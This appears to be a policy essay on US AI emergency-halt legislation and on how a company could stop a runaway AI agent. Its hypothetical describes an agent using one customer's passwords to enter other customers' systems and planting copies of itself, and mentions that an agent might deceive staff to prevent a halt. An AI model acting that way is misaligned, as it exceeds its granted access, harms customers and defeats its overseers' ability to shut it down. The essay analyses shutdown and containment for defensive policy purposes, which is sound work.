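An official who protects a favoured company by doing nothing is harder to guard against. Under H.R. 9917, the secretary "may" order a halt, and nobody could appeal against a failure to order one. American courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985. The secretary also serves at the president's pleasure, so a company with influence in the White House might avoid a halt without having any in the department. Congress could require the secretary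 to answer in writing, within a day, when the head of another agency asks for a halt. This would leave a record of any refusal, though it would not force the secretary to act.

Giving several officials the same power would make favouritism less effective but cause more needless halts. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu has put a version of this choice to the industry, asking whether it would rather deal with the federal government or with 50 states. The question is less persuasive than it sounds because Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, so companies might have to deal with both.

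Lieu hopes to pass the bill before the current Congress ends, and in January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus. The Senate may be more difficult. On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before it understood the technology (Anadolu Agency, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*).

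Paul's advice is reasonable for rules that would be hard to change. It is a weaker argument against having any emergency power, because officials have already shown that they will use export controls instead. A law that expired after two or three years unless Congress renewed it would meet part of the objection.

### Companies that wait for orders

Giving an official the power to halt a service could also make companies slower to halt it themselves. A company that halts a popular service without an order may break its contracts and will take the blame if the alarm was false. If it waits for an order, it can blame the government for the broken contracts and the false alarm. H.R. 9917 would do little to discourage waiting, because a company could watch an incident get worse, report it on the fifteenth day and still comply with the bill.

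The danger is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI stopped its tests in July without an order, and most companies will want to stop an agent that is attacking their own customers. But companies have less reason to hurry when the victims are strangers, or when the evidence is ambiguous and the product is very profitable.

Congress could deal with this by making companies responsible for acting first. The law could list a few events, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, and require the company to contain the agent as soon as it learns of one. Waiting for the secretary would then be a violation. The company would also need to have decided in advance who gives the order, including at night, so the two appointments would complement each other.

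### Four arrangements on one night

The easiest way to judge whether anything works better than a single decision-maker is to consider a particular case. Suppose a software company runs an AI agent that fixes routine computer problems for 600 customers, including a group of hospitals. One Friday night, the agent starts using one customer's passwords to enter another customer's systems, where it leaves working copies of itself. An alarm goes off at midnight, when the agent has reached ten customers.

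The company might have prepared in any of four ways:

- An automatic cut-off suspends the agent everywhere as soon as the alarm goes off.
- Any engineer on duty may suspend it, and three managers must agree before anyone restarts it. The engineer on duty acts at 12:15.
- A named executive decides at 1:00, once somebody has woken and briefed them. A group reviews the decision at 6:00.
- The company, its cloud provider and the largest customers form a unified command, which agrees on a plan at 5:00.

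The damage depends heavily on how fast the agent spreads.

| Arrangement | Customers reached if the number doubles every day | Every hour | Every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cut-off | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Any engineer may halt | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Named executive, then group review | 10 | 20 | 160 |
| Unified command | 12 | 320 | All 600 |

The delays are guesses, and a well-rehearsed unified command could meet before five in the morning. But the choice of arrangement hardly matters at the slowest rate of spread, and even an executive who decides within an hour is late at the fastest.

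The automatic cut-off has the best numbers because the example assumes it works. For it to work, engineers would have had to think of checking whether the agent used one customer's passwords on another's systems. If they had only limited its spending, it could have kept spreading all night. The cut-off would also have suspended the agent at the hospitals without anyone asking what the night staff were using it for.

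Letting any engineer halt the agent is nearly as fast and handles surprises better, because a person may notice something that nobody thought to measure. The agent would also find it hard to prevent a halt, since it would have to deceive everyone on duty. But someone who stole one engineer's password could cut off all 600 customers. An honest mistake could also do harm, because the hospitals would be without the agent until three managers agreed to restart it.

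The rule for restarting is still worth having, since requiring three people to each read the earlier warnings might have kept OpenAI from resuming its tests on July 7. Leaving the decision to one person, as on an offshore rig, is quicker but relies more on that person's judgement.

The executive acts 45 minutes later than the engineer would, but can make a larger decision. A junior engineer might suspend the agent for the ten affected customers but hesitate to do so for the other 590, several of which pay the company millions. The executive can suspend it for every customer except a hospital pharmacy that has no substitute, and explain both choices at six o'clock. The company loses this advantage if the executive is on a plane and has no deputy.

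Unified command is the slowest to start, but it can reach copies that the software company no longer controls. Those copies run on customers' or the cloud provider's machines, and the company has no right to switch them off. Each member can act on its own machines, but a customer who refuses to disconnect can leave one copy running. The members would also have to learn one another's roles before that night, which many of the agencies that responded to Hurricane Katrina had not done.

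The claim that nothing works better than a single decision-maker is therefore wrong about the first 15 minutes, when a cut-off or the engineer on duty would be faster. It is also wrong about finding the remaining copies, which needs the cooperation of people the executive can't command. It is most convincing between these two stages, when somebody has to decide whether to turn a partial halt into a complete one before the evidence is clear.

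The company can combine all four arrangements, since they apply at different times. The cut-off or the engineer could stop the agent where the alarm went off, the executive could decide about everyone else, and in the morning the unified command could take over the search for copies. The three managers would still control the restart.

A government official could do little before dawn because they would probably not know that anything had happened. The power to compel would become useful on Saturday if the company wanted to keep serving the customers who had not complained, or if a cloud provider refused to disconnect a machine still running a copy. H.R. 9917 would help with that refusal only if the provider itself met the bill's three tests.
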